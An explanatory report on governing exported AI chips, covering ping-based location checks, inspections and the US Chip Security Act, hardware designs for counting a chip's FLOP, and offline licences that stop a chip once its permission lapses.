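The authors say their ratings are judgements, not test results. A "high" rating is supposed to mean that all three kinds of adversary would find a method difficult to evade. That looks generous for timed replies, because a state laboratory is the chip holder most likely to extract a key. The rating is also not independent, because IAPS, where Grunewald works, also published the original proposal.

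The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separately reached a similar view in *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. According to the summaries in CSET's *Export Controls*, the report found that pings and physical inspections were the two best methods, and an accompanying cost-benefit analysis found pings more cost-effective. CSET recommends a ping system supplemented by a small number of inspections.

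The scale of smuggling helps explain the appeal of checking location remotely. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Once the landmark servers are running, checking another chip by ping costs almost nothing, whereas every inspection takes staff time and travel, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is short of staff and money.

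Unlike a ping, an inspector can check a data centre that has no outside connection and see whether a building has enough power and racks for the hardware it is supposed to hold. But the dummy servers in the New York case were built for an inspection, and according to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet against a list submitted earlier, make sure the equipment works, and look for signs that someone has moved the stickers. They also suggest using a chip's attestation to confirm its serial number. An inspector who timed the chip's reply from inside the building could also rule out a relay to China.

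BIS could avoid the travel by asking for chips by post. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an operator had secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 chips, a request for 50 would include at least one missing chip about 92 per cent of the time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be little trouble for honest operators, who already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

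The deadline is a weak point because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours. Under the proposal, owners would therefore use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. BIS would also need a registry of who owns which chip, and embassy staff who could recognise a fake GPU.

A sworn declaration is the cheapest evidence of a chip's location and the easiest to fake. It can still be useful in court, because a false statement gives prosecutors a specific offense to charge. But Hsu's shipping papers described H100s as adapters, and a shell company that plans to disappear has little reason to fear prosecution.

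Satellite positioning doesn't suit this task, although it would be far more precise than timing. Transformer explains that the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and that GPS is easy to spoof. An antenna on the roof would solve the signal problem, but the holder would control the cable between the antenna and the chip. Owners might also object to giving exact coordinates when the regulator only needs to know the country.

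Internet addresses are even easier to misread. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s, a Blackwell model, through monitoring pages that their operators had left open on Chinese internet addresses. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that Lava called the location "not definitive", because the operators might be routing traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. If the chips were in Singapore, for example, a timed check could have shown it, because a landmark there could have received signed replies within a couple of milliseconds.

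Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a variation in which chips regularly check that their neighbours are still there. This is less intrusive because it reveals only that the chips are together, not where they are. Stealing one server would set off an alarm, but moving a complete cluster might not. Grunewald told Transformer that a single smuggled shipment can contain as many as 10,000 GPUs.

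### When a chip never answers

If a chip doesn't reply, the verifier can't estimate its distance, and a very slow reply is hardly more useful. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of Kuala Lumpur, an area that includes all of China. Any holder can delay replies on purpose, so the verifier has to treat a chip that is always slow much like one that never replies.

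As with missing reports to Fleet Intelligence, a chip's silence becomes more suspicious the longer it lasts. Suppose smugglers have taken 200 of 10,000 exported chips and keep them all offline. If 5 per cent of the other 9,800 also fail to answer in a given week, 490 lawful chips are silent, and a silent chip has a 29 per cent chance of being smuggled. After two months, most of those 490 will have come back online. If only 0.5 per cent of all the lawful chips (49) are still silent, the chance rises to about 80 per cent.

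A chip's silence is hardest to interpret in transit, because a chip can't reply from a box or a warehouse. Most smuggling happens at this stage, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that timing would not detect a diversion then. If the buyer had to register each chip at a site and get a first reply from it by a deadline, say 60 days after delivery, a diverted chip would at least show up as overdue.

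Such a deadline might have exposed the scheme in the New York case much earlier, though it wouldn't have brought the servers back. With a deadline, the authorities would know which chips were missing and, as CNAS points out, which exporters and resellers had handled them. They could then stop those companies from buying more.

Some lawful owners will never be able to answer a remote location check because their data centres are "air-gapped", or deliberately kept off outside networks for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, notes that the bill now before Congress would allow on-site audits for such places. Without this exception, the regulator would have to treat careful operators like smugglers. But the exception also gives smugglers a reason to claim to be air-gapped, so it works only if inspections can catch false claims.

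### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The original version gave companies 180 days to comply. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then rewrote the House bill and approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

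*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's text. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require covered chips that go abroad to have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site also count.

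As Rehman reads it, the bill offers about four options, any one of which is enough, and Commerce decides which to require. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three: inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and pings. Commerce could therefore carry out the Act without timing replies to pings. News reports often go further than the bill's text by describing it as a requirement to track chips.

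Rehman, who writes as a layperson, also objects to the word "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. The obvious way to hide the diversion of chips would be to borrow someone else's for the audit. The criticism is fair, because the quoted definition doesn't require audits to be unannounced, although Commerce could still insist on it.

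The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says that the bill would also require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The 2025 Senate version had a broader reporting duty, which covered credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

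As introduced, the bill addressed compute accounting only by ordering Commerce to study further mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and to verify what work a chip does. It would not have required chips to count their computation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause from before the March rewrite that was meant to rule out mandatory kill switches. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, since the chip only has to sign a number.

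The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Senator Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed the day before to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The newspaper's sources said the text had changed very little, and it described the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". Congress still had to release and pass the full bill, as it has every year for half a century. If the Act became law in December 2026 with the one-year limit intact, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

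### The industry's objection

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined TechNet and other trade groups in asking the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 it opposed the bill, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The objection that the technology is "untested" is partly fair, because the public demonstration was rudimentary and outsiders can't examine what Nvidia showed in private. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the industry has created a catch-22 by demanding proof that the technology works at a global scale before agreeing to deploy it. That is a good answer to a demand for complete proof, but a trial on a few thousand chips, with a team paid to try to cheat the system, would be possible without any mandate.

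The claim that checking location is infeasible is much harder to defend. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software for this is "technically feasible to develop". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the proposal by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which relayed the interview, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is therefore one side's recollection of a private meeting, but it is consistent with Nvidia having built a version of the technology.

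The timetable depends on whether the chips have to change. A major design change typically takes two to three years, which would make the original 180-day timetable impossible. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the necessary key. If so, the main things missing are firmware and landmarks, and IAPS has estimated that companies could introduce the system in as little as six months.

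Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to America, a concern related to the dispute over backdoors. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that location checks could benefit these customers. If owners could cheaply prove that they still had their chips, America would have less reason to extend export controls to countries that smugglers route chips through. The November 2026 rule extended controls to several such countries, so a buyer there might now prefer a location check to a long wait for a licence.

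Nvidia has also argued that location checks are not foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to spoof than protections built into hardware, but says they would still deter smugglers, because a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is convincing if the holder has to open each chip to get its key, but less so if a single software flaw exposes the keys of a whole generation of chips. The deterrent would also be weak against a Chinese military unit that wants only one server with eight GPUs.

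## How would a chip count the work it does?

The simplest measure of a chip's use is how many hours it ran, but hours give only an upper limit on how much it computed. Suppose a data centre runs 2,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the most the cluster could do is

2,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

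The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed would put this run just over that threshold. But GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and no cluster runs at peak speed for 60 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the same chips would do about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold.

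A verifier can't just assume 40 per cent utilisation, because the real figure varies a lot. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by Nvidia engineers, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) give 35 to 50 per cent as the healthy range for training, but a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged only about 20 per cent over two weeks. Over 60 days, 4,000 H100s would perform 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation, which is below the threshold, and 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50 per cent, which is above it.

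Even an honest developer may report the wrong figure. Training software usually calculates FLOP from a formula based on the model's design, and the formula can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 288 GPUs whose software reported 54 per cent utilisation when the chips' counters showed about 26 per cent. That error overstated the work, but a developer trying to stay under a threshold could just as easily make one that understates it.

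Ansari describes three designs for counting in hardware. A chipmaker could adapt the performance counters that GPUs already have, spread thousands of small metering circuits across the chip, or put a separate trusted processor beside it.

### From busy cycles to FLOP

Existing counters already measure the work fairly well. Pedersen and colleagues estimate a GPU's utilisation from two readings:

utilisation = share of clock cycles with the tensor cores busy × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

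The second factor corrects for clock speed, because a GPU runs fewer cycles per second when it gets hot or reaches its power limit. If the tensor cores are busy in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80 per cent of its maximum, utilisation is 40 per cent. Multiplying utilisation by the chip's peak speed and the time gives the total FLOP. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

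The engineers tested this estimate on matrix multiplications of known size. After one correction, it came within two percentage points of the true utilisation. If the true utilisation were 40 per cent, the total would be off by at most a twentieth, which would matter only for a run close to the threshold.

The correction accounts for padding. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations, but a GPU works in tiles of fixed size and fills any partly empty tile with zeros, which it also multiplies. Padding adds 2 to 3 per cent to the operation count on average for large matrices whose dimensions suit the tiles, and can add more than half for very small ones. An accounting rule would have to specify whether to count the operations the hardware performed or only those the calculation required.

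The formula also leaves out arithmetic done outside the tensor cores, but a holder who avoided them to escape the count would compute at about a sixteenth of the speed on an H100. In each of the chip's processing units, the tensor cores can do 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, while the ordinary cores can do 256 32-bit operations.

### Adapting the counters

Users can control and reset today's performance counters. O'Gara and colleagues say a "secure meter" should instead keep a total that users cannot change, and that it should reset only under agreed conditions, such as the renewal of a licence.

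Such a meter needs a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Flash memory holds data without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip as fast as a GPU can't update it after every operation. Instead, the chip would keep the running total in fast memory and copy it to flash, perhaps once an hour. But fast memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a holder could cut the power every 59 minutes and almost none of the work would be recorded.

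O'Gara and colleagues suggest a capacitor that stores enough charge for the chip to save its total as the power fails. Without one, the chip could add a fixed amount to the total each time it starts. If an H100 added an hour's work at full speed, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, cutting the power would gain the holder nothing. However, the chip would also add this amount every time an honest operator restarted it, so the total would no longer be exact.

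The flash must also be secure, and only the metering circuit should have access to it. Otherwise a holder could copy its contents in January and write them back in June, erasing the record of five months of work.

A total also doesn't show when the chip did the work. If the chip is online, the verifier can note when each report arrives. A chip that reports once a year to a visiting inspector would need a trusted clock to date its records. O'Gara and colleagues propose a counter that ticks at a steady rate and corrects for temperature and pressure, since a holder might try to slow it by cooling the chip or interfering with its power supply.

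The chip would sign and send a message much as in attestation, except that the message would contain the running total. The connection between the counter and the signing circuit needs protection too, or an attacker could feed the circuit a false number.

If an operator withholds April's report, a signed running total reported in May still includes April's work, whereas the utilisation readings that Fleet Intelligence collects in May would not. Withholding a report therefore only delays discovery of that work, unless the chip never reports again.

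A meter in firmware would be the cheapest design because most of the silicon, including the counters, already exists. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) notes that public documents suggest the H100 also has secure non-volatile memory and protection against firmware rollback (returning to an older version). Petrie wanted these features for usage licences, but a firmware meter would need them too. It is unclear from the documents whether that memory could survive hourly writes for years.

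Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of the three designs against a hostile holder, because engineers built them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware. The paper recommends them for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies. For exported chips, they would suit a large operator with a reputation to protect much better than a smuggler's customers.

### Metering blocks across the chip

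*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into future chips. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't work without, such as sending data left or right. It also holds an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and rises when the block receives a valid usage licence. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block carries out, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

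A holder who cuts the power loses any remaining allowance, because it restarts from zero. The main design therefore needs no flash memory, capacitor or clock to protect the count. In a variant without a random number generator, a block permanently records how many licences it has used by burning tiny one-way connections called antifuses. About 2,000 antifuses would be enough for a licence a day over five years. This works for counting licences because a chip uses so few, but a chip could not burn an antifuse for every FLOP.

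Each block produces a fresh random number, and the authority signs a licence for it. The blocks don't send out a signed total. Petrie designed this as an off-switch, but the authority's list of licences would also serve as a usage record. If the authority has licensed a chip for 100 units of work, the chip can have done no more than 100, assuming the blocks are intact. It may have done less, because restarts waste part of the allowance. A block needs only the authority's public key to check a licence, so the holder has no secret key to extract.

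The weak point for accounting is the unit each block counts. A block that routes data counts packets, so somebody would have to work out how many FLOP usually go with each packet. The chip's holder could then look for ways to write programs that do more arithmetic per packet. To deal with programs that avoid the blocks altogether, Petrie would have auditors check that every path through the chip passes through several of them, but this would not prevent programs from doing more arithmetic per packet.

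Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip with 80 billion transistors, like the H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once designers add defences against power analysis and deliberate glitches, as smartcard makers have had to do. Even at several times the size, the blocks would occupy only a few per cent of the chip. The bigger obstacle is that they need a new chip design, so they can't be added to GPUs already in use.

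### A processor beside the accelerator

The third design comes from work on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. In *Part II* of a three-part study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects the equipment from tampering.

The guarantee processor could count the work by reading the accelerator's performance counters, examining the programs that the CPU sends to the accelerator, or estimating the work from power use. It could also have the developer's software report each calculation, then repeat a random sample and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guarantee processor powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, or about half a per cent of the chip's work.

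Repeating a sample of the declared calculations can catch a developer who declares work the chip did not do, but not one who leaves work out, which is the more likely fraud in compute accounting.

The **interlock** is a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. Its main purpose is to help expose secret work. Such work also needs data and instructions, so the guarantee processor would at least have a chance to detect them as they arrive. The interlock also lets outsiders treat the accelerator as a black box, so they need to trust much less of its internal design, which the maker usually keeps secret.

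Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the interlock, each of which involves a compromise. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with other GPUs over NVLink, and 128 over the link towards the wider network. An interlock near the memory would monitor almost everything but would have to keep up with the highest speed. They favour the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because other companies can make one and fit it to existing systems. Amazon already substitutes its own in some Nvidia racks. But data sent over NVLink would bypass the controller, so the verifier might have to treat each group of GPUs joined by NVLink as one large accelerator.

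The interlock would also encrypt data leaving the enclosure, so that only approved guarantee processors could read it and nobody could change it on the way. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting an H100's traffic would take roughly 0.5 per cent of its computing power for the network link, 3 per cent for NVLink and 11 per cent for memory. Dedicated circuits could do this work without slowing the GPU's own calculations. These are order-of-magnitude figures for encryption alone, and Ansari notes that it is still unknown how routing everything through the guarantee processor would affect performance.

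The guarantee processor would keep months of logs in its own memory, date them with its own clock and sign certificates with its own key. Putting all this in one place makes it easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats that one processor controls the entire count.

| | Adapted counters | Blocks across the chip | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Busy cycles or operations | Each block's own operations | FLOP, from counters, programs or power |
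| Where the count is | Secure memory on the chip | An allowance in each block | The processor's own memory |
| After a power cut | Flash and a capacitor preserve it | Allowance returns to zero | Stored logs remain; a new session begins |
| What the verifier gets | A signed total | Requests for licences | A signed certificate |
| Hardware needed | Possibly only new firmware | A new chip design | A new component and enclosure |
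| Main weakness | Built for debugging | Unit is not FLOP | Single point of failure |

### Counting across many chips

Large training runs use thousands of chips, which continually exchange partial results. To measure the work that went into a model, the verifier has to combine the chips' counts, but simply adding them up as data moves between chips gives the wrong answer.

Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, labelled "2,000". B does another 1,000 and sends its result back, labelled "3,000". If A adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, it counts its first 2,000 twice and gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 FLOP between them.

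The error grows quickly. If two chips have each done 1,000 FLOP and then swap totals ten times, each adding what it receives to its own total, both end up with a total of about a million instead of the true combined figure of 2,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a log with a separate entry for every chip and send the whole log with its data. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, for the others, keeps the higher of the two values. A chip's count only goes up, so the higher value is always the more recent one.

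| Step | Single total | Separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A has 2,000 | A's log: A = 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and does 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B's log: A = 2,000, B = 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 5,000 (wrong) | A's log: A = 2,000, B = 1,000; sum 3,000 |
| A does 500 more | A has 5,500 (wrong) | A's log: A = 2,500, B = 1,000; sum 3,500 |

At the end, B's log still lists A's count as 2,000. This is correct for B's data, because A's last 500 FLOP can't have influenced anything B holds. The sum of the counts in a chip's log is the amount of work that could have contributed to the data on that chip, which is the quantity a training threshold applies to. Counting this way also prevents a company from passing off one large run as several unrelated jobs if the chips doing those jobs exchange data.

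Each chip's entry in the log needs 16 bytes for an identifier and 12 for its count, so the log for a cluster of a million chips would take about 30 megabytes. A fast network controller could send that in less than a millisecond, although sending it with every small message would be wasteful. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate points in the network could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

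At the start of a job, each accelerator stays off long enough to clear its memory, and its interlock then takes a new session identifier and sets its count to zero. A developer could exploit this reset by training for a while, saving the half-finished model to a disk, restarting everything and loading the model again as though it were ordinary outside data. The paper calls this FLOP "laundering".

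The interlock records how much outside data comes in, along with a hash (a fingerprint of the data). An auditor could inspect the data and sign the same hash to confirm that the data is, for example, text written by people. The signed log from an earlier job could accompany a model saved from that job, so that the model's count continues from where it stopped.

Alternatively, the system could accept outside data only after a delay. If each job may use at most 10²⁶ FLOP and results must wait three months before another job can use them, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take more than two years. The delay would slow down a cheater, but it would also inconvenience a company with an innocent reason to load last week's data. The auditor's signature seems better for most lawful work, though an auditor checking trillions of words would have to rely on sampling.

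Even then the log misses some work. Developers often generate many attempts at a problem with one model and train another on the best of them. If a chip never sends its failed attempts to another chip, the work that went into them may not appear in the final model's log.

### What the number leaves out

Two chips with the same utilisation can do very different amounts of arithmetic, because tensor cores work faster on shorter numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists Nvidia's peak figures for the older A100: 156 trillion operations per second in the 19-bit TF32 format, 312 trillion in 16-bit formats, and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. The counter that Pedersen and colleagues use shows only that the tensor cores are busy. If the 2,000 H100s in the opening example used 8-bit integers, 40 per cent utilisation for 60 days would mean about 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations instead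 of 4.1 × 10²⁴.

Separate counters for each format would help, and Nvidia's GPUs already have some of them. But Nvidia's math library sometimes carries out TF32 calculations largely on the 16-bit circuits, so the format a program specifies can differ from the one the hardware uses. A rule could also weight each operation by its number of bits, as the American export threshold does for a chip's peak speed. An 8-bit operation would then count half as much as a 16-bit one, and the two totals above would be equal. This would be simple to administer, but a developer who can train an equally good model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would halve the count.

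Sparse arithmetic raises a similar problem. Recent Nvidia GPUs can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, finishing a calculation in as little as half the time. A rule would have to specify whether skipped operations count. Pedersen and colleagues examine five sources of error in their method but not sparsity, so it is unclear how far off the counter would be.

A count also doesn't show what the work was for. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80 per cent of a data centre for running finished models and 20 per cent for training, but actually uses all of it to train one large model. A total for each chip could not reveal this, but the logs they describe could if the chips exchange data through interlocks.

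Software can often infer the type of work from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a user could add irrelevant calculations as camouflage. Those calculations would also increase the FLOP total that the meter records.

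An earlier proposal, made by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, would have tied the work to a particular model. Chips would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and record its hash. Inspectors would later examine the logs of a sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a training history that explained how the weights changed between snapshots. As Ansari describes it, the two sides would check that history on a neutral computing cluster that both trusted. Shavit acknowledged that a secure and efficient way of checking it still had to be developed.

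Petrie and Aarne include a version of this among their options. An auditor could use it to check things that a FLOP count can't show, such as whether the declared data produced the declared model. But the developer would have to show the auditor full snapshots, code and data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

### What a usage report gives away

A FLOP count reveals far less than that, but leaking it could still do harm. Hourly totals from every chip would show when a company started and finished a large training run and how many chips it used. A rival could use this to estimate the next model's size and perhaps its release date. O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks, or even the fear of leaks, could push developers to race each other. Military users would have even more reason to object.

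In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Public opposition and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. A meter that only counts arithmetic operations would be much less intrusive, but a foreign buyer would want proof that it did nothing else.

One remedy is to check the log on site and report only the result. The guarantee processor could compare a model's log with the threshold and sign a certificate that the model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would not receive the log, and the owner would decide whether to show anyone the certificate. Petrie and Aarne also suggest releasing detailed logs only after a delay, or keeping them on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, for use after an incident.

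A certificate about one model doesn't show that the chips trained no others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared uses follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier needs to know the total work the chips did. If a cluster's meters show 100 units of work over a year and the certified jobs account for 60, the operator must explain the other 40.

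Monthly totals for a whole cluster would be enough for this comparison and would reveal much less than hourly figures for each chip. The certificates would also have to state, at least approximately, how much work each job took, because certificates that say only "below the threshold" can't be added up. Giving the operator more privacy could therefore let more unexplained work go unnoticed.

The amount of detail matters even more if the guarantee processor records every operation instead of just counting them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would produce about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte per second for 100,000 of them. Such a record would reveal much of how the model was made, so it should stay inside the enclosure.

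The owner also has to trust that the guarantee processor isn't being used to spy on them. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and letting outsiders compare randomly chosen chips with it under a microscope. This is easier with a small separate processor than with a meter inside a GPU, since Nvidia could publish the processor's design without revealing how its GPUs work. Another option is to use three processors from different makers and accept any answer that at least two of them give. Petrie and Aarne would also require several parties to approve any change to the rules, so that no government could secretly turn a FLOP meter into something more intrusive.

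### What exists so far

Nvidia already uses the method of Pedersen and colleagues to find wasted capacity across large fleets of GPUs, which shows that counting tensor-core work on that scale is practical. However, the method does not protect against a dishonest chip holder, and no GPU is publicly known to sign a running FLOP total.

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rates both on-chip metering and flexHEG's verifiable claims as "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari found no public prototype of any of the three designs as a complete meter, though a maker may have built one privately or since then.

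Parts of the flexHEG proposal are further along. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that sits outside the chip and takes detailed measurements of an accelerator's power use, but it has no interlock. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on software that uses trusted execution environments to produce a signed record of how a model was trained. The record could help a developer prove a claim about that training, but it would miss any work done with other software.

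*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) covers chips already in the field and assumes that neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. It looks for signs of real computation in the timing of calculations and the use of memory, without relying on the maker's counters or firmware. The results are statistical indications that a GPU is busy. They would help detect a meter that reads zero on a chip that is clearly working, but they don't measure how many FLOP the chip has performed.

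## Can a stolen chip be made to stop working?

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but the new holder can still use it. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, describes a data centre in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection but was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later.

Petrie proposes a dead man's switch, which lets a chip work only while it keeps receiving permission. When the permission runs out, the chip stops by itself. The term comes from the handle a train driver must keep pressing for the train to move. Petrie prefers this to sending missing chips an "off" command because the holder could block the command on their own network, and it would never reach a chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

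This also makes it less of a problem if a chip doesn't report. The verifier wouldn't need to know whether the chip was still in its data centre or had left the country, because in either case it would stop working unless someone asked for more permission.

### One licence, step by step

Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip needs no connection of its own. The owner can carry the messages back and forth on a memory stick. The licence is a short digital message to the chip, separate from the legal export licence that the Commerce Department issues. Petrie's version works like this:

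1. **Number.** The chip generates a fresh random number, and the owner passes it to the authority, which might be a regulator or a treaty body.
2. **Signature.** If the authority agrees that the owner may keep using the chip, it signs the number with its secret key. The result is the licence.
3. **Check.** The chip tests the signature with the authority's public key, which the maker built into it, and confirms that the number is the one it issued.
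4. **Allowance.** The chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. **Use.** The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops.

A holder can't forge a licence without the secret key. Reusing a licence or copying it to another chip also fails, because each licence works with only one number. The numbers are 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that a new number has about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching the number for any of 36 trillion earlier licences.

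O'Gara and colleagues describe a version without random numbers. Each licence names its chip and is numbered in sequence, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. The authority could then issue several months of licences in advance. But the chip would have to store the last number in memory that kept its contents without power and that the holder couldn't reset.

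### How much could a thief still do?

An allowance can be an amount of work or a length of time. Foster suggests a licence that lasts six months. Each time the chip began to start up, it would check the licence against a trusted clock, and it would not finish starting if the licence had expired. He says Nvidia's GPU modules already contain a suitable timer.

A six-month licence would give a thief time to do a lot of computation. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so 10,000 of them, stolen the day after a renewal, could do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before their licences ran out, which is six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With daily licences, the figure would be about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the chip checks its licence only when it starts, a thief can keep using it after the expiry date by never restarting it.

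Petrie's design leaves the thief much less, because the allowance falls to zero whenever the chip loses power. Moving a chip to another country requires unplugging it, so a chip stolen from a working data centre or diverted in transit, where most smuggling happens, would arrive with no allowance.

The new holder would then need a licence, and might well get one. The Southeast Asian firm in the New York indictment was an ordinary customer on paper. Such a firm could keep requesting licences for servers it had already sent to China, and the authority would have no reason to refuse unless it knew where the servers were. The authority could require a timed location check with every request. For an air-gapped data centre, an inspector could deliver the licences by hand.

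Even then, the authority would have to know which chip each request came from. The security blocks in Petrie's main design hold no secret, so a random number doesn't prove which chip generated it. A dishonest operator could submit numbers from smuggled chips in place of numbers from its own chips. Each chip could sign its numbers with its attestation key to prevent this, but that would reintroduce a secret that the holder could try to extract.

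Licensing by itself does little to prevent the misuse of chips that stay where they are supposed to be. A cloud company could rent its chips to a forbidden customer and still pass a location check at every renewal. Foster sees renewal as a chance to ask operators what they have been doing with their chips. An operator who had stopped reporting would have to explain why before getting a license for another six months. A tamper-resistant usage record would let the authority check at least part of the operator's answer.

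### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie first proposed running the licence check in firmware, using security hardware that chips already have. That would be the quickest option, but an attacker with good laboratory equipment might need to defeat only one component. The later design, described in a September 2025 paper, puts a separate check in each of thousands of security blocks.

In computer security, an attacker usually has to succeed only once. Petrie argues that with thousands of independent blocks, the attacker would have to succeed many times, disabling most of the blocks without damaging the rest of the chip. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Stopping a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

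Each block has roughly 40,000 transistors, most of them in the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. The random number generator can be a ring oscillator, a loop of gates with slightly unpredictable timing, and one published version uses only 70 transistors. Because each block is so small, 10,000 of them would fit in about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

In each block, designers would put the licence-check transistors right next to those that do the block's share of the chip's essential work, so that anyone trying to cut out the check would risk breaking the chip. An ordinary controller elsewhere on the chip would collect the random numbers and hand out the licences. It wouldn't need special protection, because the blocks' security wouldn't depend on anything outside them.

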